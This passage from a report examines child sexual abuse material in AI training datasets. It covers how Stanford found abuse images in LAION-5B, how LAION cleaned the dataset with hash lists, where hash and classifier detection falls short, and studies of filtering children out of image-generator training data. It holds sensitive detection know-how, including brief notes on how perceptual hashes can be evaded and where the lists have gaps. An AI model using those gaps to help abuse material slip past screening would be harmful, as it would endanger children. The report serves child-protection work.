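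Review takes time and exposes people to abuse images. At ten seconds a file, one person would need about 3,050 hours to check 1.1 million matches, well over a year of full-time work. A second automatic filter that ruled out 95% of the false positives and kept all the true matches would leave about 59,000 files, which would take 164 hours to check. Only 7.4% of those would be true matches, so people would still need to review them. The files that the second filter rules out should also stay out of the training data, because a real filter will sometimes rule out true matches.

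Abuse images stay online while matches await review. Reviewers can reduce the delay by checking the closest matches first and reporting each confirmed file immediately instead of waiting to finish the whole batch. Amazon's original approach was faster in theory, but its reports contained no addresses, so the speed didn't help get the images taken down.

A team that cannot lawfully review files can still use a loose match threshold to decide which ones to remove. Before reporting any matches, the team should ask a hotline which ones it wants, probably the exact ones first, and in what format. If the hotline also accepts looser matches, the team should label them as unreviewed, state that they come from training data, and estimate how many are false.

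## LAION-5B: how abuse images were found and what the lists caught

Outsiders know only what Amazon and NCMEC chose to publish about Amazon's scan. LAION-5B is much better documented. Anyone could download it, so a Stanford team could search it without LAION's help, and LAION later published a dated log of how it cleaned the data. In 2021, LAION used a filter it had designed itself, which let abuse images through.

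### LAION's own filter

Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, described the filter for LAION's earlier, smaller dataset, and LAION cited this description when it later defended LAION-5B. The filter used CLIP, the model that had already scored how well each caption fitted its picture, to measure how close each picture was to a list of categories, some of them sexual. LAION then tagged sexual content in each picture as likely, possible or unlikely. The program discarded a picture with either of the first two tags if its caption contained a word related to children or if CLIP placed the picture close to a category related to children.

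An abuse image that CLIP tagged as unlikely to be sexual never reached the caption check. The last check must also have covered only images tagged as likely to be sexual, because otherwise it would have removed ordinary photographs of children, and LAION kept many of those. None of the steps compared files with a hash list.

LAION checked the tags by hand on 3,456 samples from the finished dataset and found 12 sexual images. The filter had tagged four of them, and it had wrongly tagged 73 harmless samples. With only 12 sexual images, the true share it caught could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%, and the sample excludes whatever the filter had already deleted. Twelve in 3,456 works out at about 1.4 million of the dataset's 413 million pairs, but Schuhmann thought the tagging errors did not matter because sexual images made up less than 1% of the total.

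LAION deliberately set the filter to delete too much. Schuhmann writes that it removed many harmless samples and that this was fine because there was a vast supply of new ones. The reasoning is sound, but deleting too much could not make up for a model that often missed the material it was meant to detect.

David Thiel led the Stanford study as chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory. In 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), he criticises LAION for designing the filter apparently without consulting any child safety experts. LAION replied that it was working with IWF to find and remove illegal content, but did not say when that work had started. The filter was more than two years old by then, so LAION may have started working with IWF after designing it.

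In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said that some of LAION's category words made sense, but others were legal concepts that an image model has never learned, and people who post abuse images do not label them in legal language. He also said that with a child safety organisation's help, LAION could have filtered out "100% of all known samples" as it built the dataset. That is too optimistic, because even perceptual hashes miss some copies, but hash matching would have caught many images that the CLIP filter let through.

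Working alone also exposed other people to legal risk. Volunteers ran much of the crawl for the 2021 dataset on their own computers, which downloaded each image before the filter checked it. Schuhmann thanks friends and relatives who "did not know what they were helping with". Any abuse images in the crawl may have passed through their computers.

### Early warnings

LAION's leaders knew the filter might miss illegal data. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how it dealt with such data. The lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that LAION had tried to remove it but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". The same year, outside researchers reported finding pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs in LAION-400M.

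LAION-5B won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the most influential AI conferences. The reviews raised severe ethical concerns about harmful and copyrighted images, according to *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024). The ethics reviewers still recommended accepting the LAION-5B paper, after acknowledging that LAION would share the dataset anyway.

In August 2022 a user told Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, about an entry that seemed to relate to paedophilia. One of LAION-5B's engineers answered in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway because of the caption. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later called the seven-month delay "highly questionable". After Champandard raised the subject publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM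 and had found none. This was weak reassurance, because people who have no hash list and may not lawfully open a suspicious file will usually find nothing even if the dataset contains CSAM.

Champandard then told Stanford about a link with a caption that appeared to describe child exploitation.

### How the Stanford team searched

Thiel's team began work in September 2023 by sending a sample based on the tip to PhotoDNA, but nothing matched. They then built a larger search, which *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes as combining perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, a similarity search and classifiers. Different organisations handled different parts of the search.

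The Stanford team started with the links that LAION's tags marked as most likely to be sexual, and sent the addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. Microsoft's computers fetched the images, so Stanford did not have to download them. By default, Thiel told Hendrix, the service accepted five requests a second. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links in LAION-5B would take 37 years, so the team had to choose which links to send.

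C3P's analysts, who may lawfully view such material, then examined the matches. They removed false positives, recorded the kind of abuse, and marked images in which they could not judge the person's age. The team needed these results before it could search for images similar to the confirmed ones. Thiel explained that a false positive, such as a photograph of a toaster, would have spoiled that search.

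LAION-5B came with CLIP's numerical description of each picture, and the team used a similarity search to find descriptions close to those of confirmed abuse images. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which the team also sent to PhotoDNA.

PhotoDNA recognises only known material, so the team used a classifier made by Thorn, run in a temporary cloud environment, to check candidates that PhotoDNA had not flagged. C3P received the highest-scoring links. Outside organisations confirmed many of the new candidates as abuse images, so the dataset evidently contained material that PhotoDNA could not find.

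Finally, the team compared NCMEC's database of cryptographic hashes of known CSAM with the exact hashes in LAION's metadata. Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it", because any change to a file prevents a match. But the method took very little computation and needed no working link, so it suited a dataset of this size.

The known images came from many places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. Many large platforms check uploads against hash lists, but Thiel suspects that much of the material was uploaded before the checks began or before list makers added its hashes. A dataset builder therefore cannot assume that an image is safe because it comes from a platform that scans. Thiel recommends that platforms scan what they already hold.

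### 3,226 suspected, 1,008 validated

The study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION describes the 1,008 slightly more cautiously, as links to either "CSAM" or "likely CSAM". The dataset contained one validated instance for every 5.8 million links.

The other 2,218 were not necessarily false positives, because a link could stop working before an analyst opened it, or the analyst could be unable to tell the person's age. The confirmed share, 31% (1,008 of 3,226), therefore does not measure the search's precision.

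Press reports give other numbers. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) gives "over 1,000", Gupta gives at least 1,679, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gives 1,673. None makes clear which hits it is counting. Readers may also have used different versions, because Stanford's record lists six revisions in the week after publication and a seventh on 23 April 2024. LAION still used 1,008 four months after the last revision, so 1,008 is the safest figure to cite for validated instances. The figure of 3,226 appeared in a story based on a prepublication copy from Stanford.

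Thiel's report describes its count as "inherently a significant undercount". Hash lists are incomplete and classifiers make mistakes. The team did not have the images that LAION had originally downloaded, and about 30% of the links it checked were already dead. The search also concentrated on more than 32 million data points, or about half a percent of LAION-5B, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The team chose these because they were the most likely to contain abuse images, so the rest of the dataset should contain far fewer per million, but probably still some.

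According to the report's most widely quoted sentence, anyone who had downloaded the dataset's images in late 2023 possessed "thousands of illegal images". About one thousand were validated. Reaching "thousands" requires counting suspected instances and whatever the search missed, so the claim is a reasonable inference but less firmly established.

Stanford scanned only LAION-5B for the study. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that the dataset's builders seemed to be AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures, but he suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. His team could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it, while most companies keep their training data secret.

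### The takedown and LAION's complaint

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It urged everyone who had a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected links. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said that European data protection law also required the immediate deletion of any CSAM data.

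When LAION released the cleaned dataset the following August, it said it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the images for weeks or even months. Computer security researchers normally tell the organisation responsible for a flaw first, so that it has time to act. LAION argues that Stanford should have done the same, and that the delay left harmful links available for longer than necessary.

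Eight months before LAION published its complaint, Thiel told 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before publishing the study. He said the study was not "some kind of gotcha for any of the parties involved", but that people had made important mistakes at several stages. Stanford does not seem to have published a reply to the complaint, and the Stanford Internet Observatory closed in 2024.

LAION is right about the timing, because it took the dataset down within a day of hearing about the problem, and a private warning in November would probably have stopped new downloads several weeks earlier. Stanford did report the image addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which can get the images themselves taken offline. Removing the images protects the children more directly than warning LAION, but Stanford could have done both.

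Stanford had some reason to doubt that a private report would work. The tipster had been unable to get anyone to act, and the earlier complaint on Hugging Face had taken seven months. But those reports concerned suspicious captions. A list of matches that C3P had confirmed would have been much harder to ignore, as LAION's response in December suggests. Anyone who finds similar material should report it first to a hotline, then privately to the maintainer with a short deadline, and only then to the press.

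### The clean-up, list by list

Between February and April 2024, LAION compared the image hashes it had stored in early 2023 with lists from IWF, C3P and Stanford:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes received | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF, first download | 1.5 million | 11 |
| IWF, fuller download | 2.2 million | 18, including the first 11 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
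| All sources, after removing overlaps | | 2,236 |

LAION's first download of IWF's hash list left out grid images and some other entries. LAION repeated the request with an extra option, which added 700,000 hashes and six matches. IWF also supplied hashes of web addresses, one of which matched. A dataset builder who accepts a list keeper's default download may therefore be searching with only part of the list, and should ask what the download omits.

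C3P's list was about six times as long as IWF's but matched about 63 times as many links. LAION does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that C3P's Project Arachnid crawls the web, so C3P may hold the same files a dataset builder would download. Many of IWF's hashes come from police seizures, where the same picture may exist as a different file. If so, the source of a list's hashes can matter more than the list's length when matching is exact.

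Stanford's list was much smaller than the others but produced the most matches, which is unsurprising because Stanford had built it by searching this dataset. It is more surprising that at least 1,400 of its 3,114 hashes matched nothing. Each link has only one stored image, so the 1,714 matching links can account for at most 1,714 hashes. Some images may have changed between early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and that autumn, when Stanford did its search.

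In May, Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group that had found private photographs of children in the dataset, also sent LAION 399 links. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the images. The photographs were legal, so no CSAM hash list would have included them. LAION confirmed private information in only some of the 399 but removed every link that matched. These links are not part of the 2,236.

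### How far the lists overlapped

The three final match counts add up to 2,861 (18 + 1,129 + 1,714). LAION removed only 2,236 links because some matched more than one list. LAION does not give the overlaps, but the difference between the two totals is 625 repeat matches.

Stanford's hashes matched 1,714 of the 2,236 links, so the other 522 matched only the hotlines' lists. The two hotlines' lists together matched at most 1,147 links (18 for IWF and 1,129 for C3P), so at least 1,089 links matched only Stanford's hashes. If C3P's list also matched all 18 of IWF's links, that number rises to 1,107.

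| Matched by | Links | Share of all removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's hashes only | 1,089 to 1,107 | 49% to 50% |
| Stanford's hashes and at least one hotline's | 607 to 625 | 27% to 28% |
| Hotlines' hashes only | 522 | 23% |

*Calculated from LAION's published totals.*

A dataset builder with only the hotlines' 16.2 million hashes would have found about half of the links that LAION eventually removed. That is a poor result for two large lists, probably mainly because exact matching misses altered copies. Stanford had found much of its material with PhotoDNA, which also catches those copies.

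Stanford's hashes probably covered all 1,008 validated links. If so, at most 625 of those links also matched a hotline's list, and at least 383 did not. C3P's list of 14 million exact hashes therefore probably missed images in March 2024 that C3P had helped to confirm in late 2023.

The 522 links that Stanford missed show one advantage of exact matching. Stanford spent months on a sophisticated search of a small part of the dataset, while LAION could easily compare all its stored hashes with the lists.

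Later descriptions of the clean-up tend to give the hotlines' lists too much credit. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) presents a dataset drawn from the cleaned release, and says that matching against more than 16 million hashes identified the 2,236 links. Those hashes identified at most 1,147 of them. The rest came from Stanford's list of 3,114 entries, which existed only because of a special investigation of LAION-5B, so a new dataset starts without such a list.

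### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM known to IWF and C3P in July 2024. It argues that the real number is probably much lower, because hotlines work to get known images taken down and many of the links must be dead. It also says the result "clearly refutes" claims that LAION-5B contained many thousands of links to suspected CSAM.

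This would be an upper bound only if the matching found every link to known material, which exact matching cannot do. If a website had re-saved a listed image before LAION hashed it, the image would have stayed in the dataset unless Stanford happened to find it. Stanford closely searched only about half a percent of the links. Altered copies of listed images could remain in the rest of the dataset, and nobody has published a perceptual scan that would reveal them.

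LAION limits its formal claim to material known to its partners, but drops this limit when it rejects higher estimates of the total. The total also includes abuse images that no hotline has seen. Stanford's classifier search found some of these, and outside organisations confirmed them. Matching against lists, however long, cannot show how many others there are.

The count of 2,236 may also be too high, because a few of the matches may not be CSAM. LAION did not open any of the links, so nobody has checked all 2,236. Some entries on the lists may be wrong, and the fuller IWF download included images that IWF does not class as self-evident.

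LAION also estimates that 1,228 of the 2,236 links are very likely dead, by subtracting the 1,008 that Stanford reported as live. But the 1,008 are only the links that outside organisations validated, not all the links that worked. Stanford's hashes alone matched at least 706 links outside that group, and some of these may have led to working images that C3P could not classify.

Whether a link is now dead matters much less for models that developers have already trained than for someone who might open it today. If an image was online when a developer downloaded the dataset in 2022, the developer's model may have learned from it, even if a hotline had the image removed a month later.

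Thiel's own estimates are higher but not much more certain. He told Hendrix that the true amount was probably at least 30% more than his team could find, because of dead links, and perhaps 50% more. His "gut feeling" was two to five times as much. The lower estimates fit the share of dead links. If 30% of the abuse links had died, the same share as for links in general, the original number would have been 43% higher than the number still working. The higher estimate rests on his judgment of how much ambiguous and unlisted material there was. But he also said the problem was "not massively bigger" than what the team had detected.

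The overlaps between the lists cannot settle how many abuse images the original dataset contained either. Statisticians sometimes estimate an unseen total from how often two independent searches find the same items, but these searches were not independent, because C3P confirmed Stanford's matches and also supplied the largest list for the clean-up. The figure of 2,236 is best read as the number of links that LAION had specific grounds to remove. The number of abuse images could be lower or higher, and LAION's evidence does not rule out several thousand.

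### Removing links without publishing a map

If LAION had removed only those 2,236 links, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have compared it with the new version to get a list of suspected child abuse images. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of the DataComp dataset, warns of the same risk for any dataset that people have already copied.

Thiel said he had expected that finding the images and removing them from the dataset would be enough, but he changed his mind during the study. Dataset hosts keep a public history of every change, so a precise deletion would record exactly which addresses had been removed. He concluded that LAION-5B needed a much more drastic overhaul, such as removing all explicit images or all images of children, and told 404 Media that websites should stop offering it for download.

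LAION chose a milder version of the overhaul. It removed the matched links along with millions of others that its tags and a list of suspicious words had picked out. This time, child protection organisations had recommended the words. There are two cleaned versions:

| Version | Links removed along with the matches | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | 65 million | 1.1% |
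| Re-LAION-5B research-safe, without most sexual images | 176 million | 3.0% |

In the first version, LAION removed about 29,000 links for every one that matched a hash, so people who clean an old copy by comparing it with the new one do not learn which links matched. The wider removal probably also took out some abuse images that were on no list. Losing 1% of its links does very little harm to a dataset of this size.

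The protection depends on which other links are removed as well as how many. Links chosen at random could differ from the matched ones in obvious ways, so LAION was right to use a filter based on what it had learned about the matches. LAION says it is safe for people to compare the old and new versions, but does not describe any test of this. Other dataset builders should agree on the method with a hotline before they publish anything, and should not release a corrected version that differs from the old one only in the matches.

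Removing 176 million links from 5.85 billion should leave about 5.67 billion, but LAION gives the size of the cleaned dataset as 5.53 billion and does not explain the difference of roughly 150 million. The missing links may have nothing to do with safety, but a user who deletes every row missing from the new version should expect to lose more than LAION's percentages suggest.

The new release adds no links, and its stored hashes let users reject any image that has changed since LAION computed its hash. An image that passes may still be harmful, because LAION checked only for exact hash matches and used lists that ran only to July 2024. Anyone with access to a newer list could use the stored hashes to repeat the check without downloading the images again.

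### Old copies and trained models

LAION asked everyone still using LAION-5B to switch to the cleaned version, but could not force them to. It had earlier warned against building products with LAION-5B without careful investigation, yet companies used it extensively to train commercial models, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. LAION gives a stronger warning with the new release, which it says is for academic research and not for industry.

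Some later dataset builders do rely on the cleaned release. The MONET team used it to decide which LAION images to keep, and *Structured Captions* draws its 19 million images from it. These datasets benefit from LAION's clean-up, but they also inherit any abuse images it missed.

Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on the old version. Thiel's report called for the withdrawal of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, unless their developers had added safety measures. In December 2023, he estimated that there were probably thousands of such models and knew of no platform that had removed any. When LAION released the cleaned dataset, he praised its "significant improvements" but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

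Stability AI, which had helped fund LAION-5B, told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI said it had trained its own models on a filtered part of the dataset and later adjusted those models to reduce remaining problems. It did not say that the filtering had included checking images against a hash list.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset and more than eight months after the Stanford report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company as calling this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Runway did not mention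 child abuse images in the quoted statement, so it is unclear whether the Stanford report, Harris's question or routine maintenance prompted the removal.

By then, people had been downloading and modifying the model for almost two years. In a case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024) in November, Thorn found that offenders were still using models built on it.

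## What remains after a clean scan

A scan with no hits shows that no file matched a particular list on a particular day. The dataset can still contain abuse images that nobody had listed, as LAION-5B did, as well as video and text that the scan didn't check.

### Images that nobody had listed

Hotlines keep receiving abuse images they have never seen before. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, runs a system for its members to exchange records of suspected CSAM. According to INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026), members exchanged 4.78 million records in 2025, and 28% of these, about 1.3 million, were new content that an analyst had to review. The total was more than five times the 2024 total, so some of the increase may come from hotlines sharing more. Some of the new files will have turned out to be legal.

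IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos as child sexual abuse in 2025, and 317,101 of them were new to its list. Unless IWF also withdrew many entries, the list grew by about 11%, so a builder who scanned a dataset at the end of 2024 lacked roughly one in ten of the entries available a year later. Thorn's collection of image hashes grew by about a third in 2025, to 6.3 million, according to Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026).

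New entries on a hash list often come from old images. An image may have been online for years before an analyst assessed it, so a new entry can match a file in a crawl from 2020. The builder therefore has good reason to repeat the scan before each training run. If the builder has stored both cryptographic and perceptual hashes of the files, a repeat scan only has to compare them with entries added since the last one.

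### AI-generated images

IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times the 2025 average. Both comparisons use the 2025 total of 4,512 from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a total of 4,586, which would make the increase 38%.

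These are counts of what IWF's analysts found and had time to assess, so the number of such images online could be growing faster or more slowly than the counts. NCMEC, which receives far more material, has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since 2023.

AI-generated images were only about 1% of the abuse images IWF acted on in 2025. How much they matter to a dataset depends mostly on when the crawler collected it. IWF's analysts first saw such images in the spring of 2023, so a crawl from 2021 probably contains very few. A crawl from the summer of 2026 could contain many that aren't on any hash list.

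Hash lists cover AI-generated images once an analyst has seen them. In Britain, the law treats an AI-generated image as a photograph if nobody could tell the two apart, and IWF adds these images to its main hash list. Cartoon-like images go on a separate list. But a generator can produce many different pictures in the time an analyst takes to assess one, and a hash of one picture will not normally match the others. IWF's analysts often see new AI-generated images of well-known victims, which would be missing even from a list of every photograph of those children.

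It has become harder for dataset builders to avoid the problem by removing everything that looks AI-generated. IWF's analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they also saw grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts often know that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts.

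### Unclear ages

Hash lists cover older teenagers less well than young children, so a clean scan is weaker evidence that a dataset contains no abuse images of older teenagers. Close-ups and partly hidden figures are hard to classify whatever the person's age. One police record identifying an older victim can lead an IWF analyst to remove images of that person from hundreds of web addresses. Until the police identify the victim, the same images may not be on any list, although they are just as illegal.

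If trained assessors cannot tell a person's age from a picture, a dataset builder cannot either. The builder can leave out sexual images of anyone who might be under 18, or leave out all sexual images, which removes the need to decide about age.

### Video and text

Companies sent NCMEC 26.3 million videos in 2025, nearly as many as images, and 7.3 million of the videos were unique. Yet about 95% of the entries on IWF's list are images. Anyone screening a video dataset therefore needs to check how many videos a list covers and which video hash it uses.

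Video lists are also changing quickly. Thorn added 50 million video hashes in 2025, bringing its total to 64 million, so a scan at the start of the year would have used less than a quarter of the hashes available at the end. One video can have many hashes, so these figures are not counts of videos. AI-generated abuse videos have increased even faster than AI-generated abuse images. IWF identified 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

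Image and video hashes do not detect text, as Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* points out. A web crawl may contain stories that sexualise children, grooming messages from adults, or the names of victims. NCMEC asks platforms to remove text that reveals personal information about an identified victim, even if no image accompanies it. Anyone who removes an abuse image from a captioned dataset should therefore check whether its caption also appears elsewhere in the data.

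Whether text alone is illegal depends on the country. The IWF says a proposed European Union directive would make it a crime to produce or share text intended to encourage or facilitate child sexual abuse.

Thorn has offered a text classifier since 2024. In 2025 the classifier processed 318.6 million lines and flagged 1.3 million, or 0.4%, as possible child exploitation. Thorn built it for platforms that need to find dangerous conversations, and trained it on confirmed messages. A web crawl contains other kinds of writing, including court judgments, news reports and survivors' own accounts, which use much of the same vocabulary. A builder should test the classifier on such harmless pages before deleting everything it flags, or the dataset may lose most of what survivors have written.

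### Deliberate evasion

Published research finds that people can deliberately defeat perceptual hashes, and Ofcom warns against using them without considering this risk.

Deliberate evasion is a smaller risk for a scraped dataset than for a platform. People who alter abuse images usually do so to get them past a platform's upload check, and have no reason to think about a dataset filter that may run years later. Most copies in a crawl differ from the original because a website resized or recompressed them, and perceptual hashing handles those changes well.

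Platforms that already scan uploads remove the copies their tools recognise, so any abuse images a crawler finds there are more likely to be ones the tools missed, either by accident or because someone intended them to be missed. If the dataset builder uses the same hash function and the same list, the second scan will tend to miss them too. Using a different hash function, an additional list or a classifier helps.

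### What classifiers add

A developer needs confirmed examples to train a CSAM classifier, but almost nobody may lawfully hold them. Thorn trains its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline. Customers receive the trained model and never see the training images.

During 2025, according to Thorn, customers of its Safer product processed 415.4 billion files:

| Method | Files flagged | Share of all files processed |
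|---|---|---|
| Matching with hashes of known CSAM | 1,458,545 | 1 in 285,000 |
| Classifier, possible new CSAM | More than 3.84 million | About 1 in 108,000 |

*The shares follow from Thorn's totals.*

The classifier flagged more than 2.6 files for every hash match. If most of the flags were correct, hash lists would miss more CSAM on these platforms than they find. But Thorn describes the flagged files as *potential* new material and does not report how many its customers confirmed. Thorn also has a financial interest in a large number because it sells the classifier, which Thorn (2025) advertises for screening image and video training datasets.

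The totals put a rough upper limit on the classifier's false-positive rate. If it examined all 415.4 billion files and every flag was wrong, it flagged about one harmless file in 108,000. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at most about 46,000 files in a dataset of five billion. However, some of Thorn's customers may use only hash matching, and if the classifier examined a tenth of the files, the limit would be ten times as high. The rate could also be higher for a web crawl, because its files differ from those people upload to platforms.

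A builder could safely delete even 460,000 harmless files, but reporting them all would repeat Amazon's mistake. A classifier's result is also weaker evidence than a hash match, because no analyst has seen the file. The builder should therefore ask a hotline which flagged files it will review. When a reviewer confirms a new image, a list keeper can add its hash so that ordinary scans will find it.

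The totals don't measure recall, because nobody counted the abuse images that the classifier missed. A classifier learns from material that companies have reported and analysts have confirmed, so it will probably do worse on images of older teenagers and on kinds of images that analysts rarely see. A dataset that passes both a hash scan and a classifier is cleaner than one that passes only a hash scan, but nobody can quantify the difference.

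Outsiders can't easily test these tools. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) states that most organisations have no access to CSAM and that no public benchmark exists for evaluating systems that detect harmful prompts or outputs. Thorn, one of the main suppliers of these tools, produced the paper with Carnegie Mellon University and so acknowledges the problem. A body that may lawfully hold the images could run competing classifiers on the same hidden test set and publish the results without showing suppliers the images.

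The regulator Ofcom has consulted on measures to improve the detection of unhashed CSAM, but these concern online services, not training data.

### Can a model combine what it learned separately?

Even if a scan found every abuse image in a dataset and the developer removed them all, the resulting model might still be able to produce CSAM. Image generators can combine concepts that never appeared together in their training data. For example, a model trained on separate pictures of horses and astronauts can draw an astronaut on a horse.

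Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, divide the American legal definition of CSAM into two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that learned about children from family photographs and about sex from adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if known CSAM was removed from its training data.

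How people misuse existing models provides some evidence for this. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, describes offenders using the same open-source models and techniques that had made realistic adult content possible. But Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used of these models, was trained on a dataset that contained CSAM, so its misuse cannot show whether the model combined two kinds of legal images or learned from illegal ones.

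The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow their recommendations. In Koltermann (2026), *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Creţu says that many companies publicly support such measures without disclosing which ones they have adopted or how well they work.

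A developer can avoid having both children and sexual content in a dataset by removing either one. Creţu and colleagues chose to study removing children because "child" is more clearly defined than "sexually explicit conduct", which makes it easier to check whether a filter worked. Removing sexual content has a mixed record. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that scored high for sexual content, but later researchers showed that the model could still generate explicit pictures. Another team removed every image of a person, and its model could no longer draw people, a loss few developers would accept.

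### The study with a harmless stand-in

Researchers are not allowed to generate CSAM to test a safeguard, so Creţu and colleagues used images of children wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. They asked how much harder it becomes to generate such images after a developer has removed children from the training data.

They began by testing more than 20 automated ways of detecting children, using pictures, captions or both. People had already labelled one set of test images, which came from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. The researchers labelled another set themselves, from LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M in which software had detected a human face. The methods that found the most children used the picture and the caption together:

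| Test set | Images | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 10,000 | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | 2,000 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

The best detector therefore missed about one child image in 16. In a dataset of two billion images where 7% show children, it would miss about 8.5 million images of children. The labellers themselves could not agree on whether 63 of the 10,000 CC3M images showed a child.

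The researchers then removed from both datasets everything flagged by the method that had worked best on CC3M, which cut each dataset by about 27%. On LAION-Face, the method found only 87.3% of the images of children, missing an estimated 519,000 of about 4.1 million. By the same estimates, about three in five of the images it removed from LAION-Face showed no child.

Computing time is a lesser obstacle. Filtering the 34.3 million images in LAION-Face took eight powerful graphics processors nine days. At that speed, the same machines would need about three and a half years to filter five billion images. A company with 800 such processors could do it in less than two weeks.

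For each dataset, the researchers trained one image generator on the full data and another on the filtered data, keeping everything else as similar as they could. Human raters judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses. Filtering made such pictures only modestly harder to obtain, though the children in them looked older. Creţu told Koltermann that getting them was "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

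Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model has learned. Even if the filter is perfect, anyone who has the weights can train the model further and teach it what the developer filtered out. The researchers tested this with a model trained before a certain cartoon character existed. The model could not draw the character at first, but could after further training.

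Filtering also affected images of other things. Models trained on the filtered data generated older women when prompted for a mother, and the one trained on LAION-Face was worse at generating playgrounds. Using a detector with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects and introduced others. A standard measure of image quality showed no significant change in most tests, so a developer relying on it alone could easily miss these side effects.

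The paper acknowledges that its stand-in, images of children wearing glasses, has limits. These images are simpler than abuse images, nearly always show a face, and may be easier for a model to compose. The researchers could not afford to train models as large as commercial ones. They expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, since more child images would remain. They tested only filtering, but a company that runs its own model can also check requests and outputs.

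The results are also hard to apply to CSAM because some of the child images that the filter missed may have shown children wearing glasses, so the filtered models could have learned the combination directly. The main experiment therefore does not show how well a model combines two things it has only seen apart. The researchers also did not test the effect of using a hash list alone, which removes known CSAM but keeps both children and adult sexual content in the dataset. Kale and colleagues list the effect of incomplete cleaning as an open problem. They cite research suggesting that a model needs a critical number of examples before it can combine concepts, so imperfect removal could still help, but nobody knows that number for CSAM.

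Removing adult sexual content, rather than images of children, looks like the more practical way for most developers to keep the two apart. LAION took out most of its sexual images, along with the hash matches, by removing 3% of its links, while the child filter removed 27% of images. The comparison is rough because the datasets and filters differ, and no published test shows which choice does more to prevent CSAM. But images of children, parents and playgrounds are much more useful than pornography for training a model that draws pictures for the general public.

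### Why removal matters anyway

Nobody in this debate proposes leaving abuse images in training data, although some readers may conclude from the study that removing them achieves little. Creţu and colleagues treat CSAM as the minimum that any filter must remove, because a well-trained model can generate the kinds of things it saw in training. They argue that developers must do more than remove it.

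There are also reasons to remove abuse images that do not depend on what a model can produce. Each copy of a dataset containing such an image is another copy of a record of a crime against a child, and thousands of people may have copies without knowing it. IWF says that training a model on photographs of abuse directly re-victimises survivors. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* recommends that developers check their training data for abuse material and that websites stop hosting models trained on it.

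A developer who possesses an abuse image may be committing an offence whether or not any model ever learns from it. This legal reason for removing such images applies equally to datasets for models that only label pictures and cannot generate them.

Removing an image before training is also far easier than removing it afterwards. Kale and colleagues argue that if CSAM turns up in a finished model's training data, the developer should be able to guarantee that it doesn't affect the model's output. Existing methods for making a model forget are likely to work but not certain to, and determined users can get around them. The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the images, which Kale and colleagues call prohibitively expensive.

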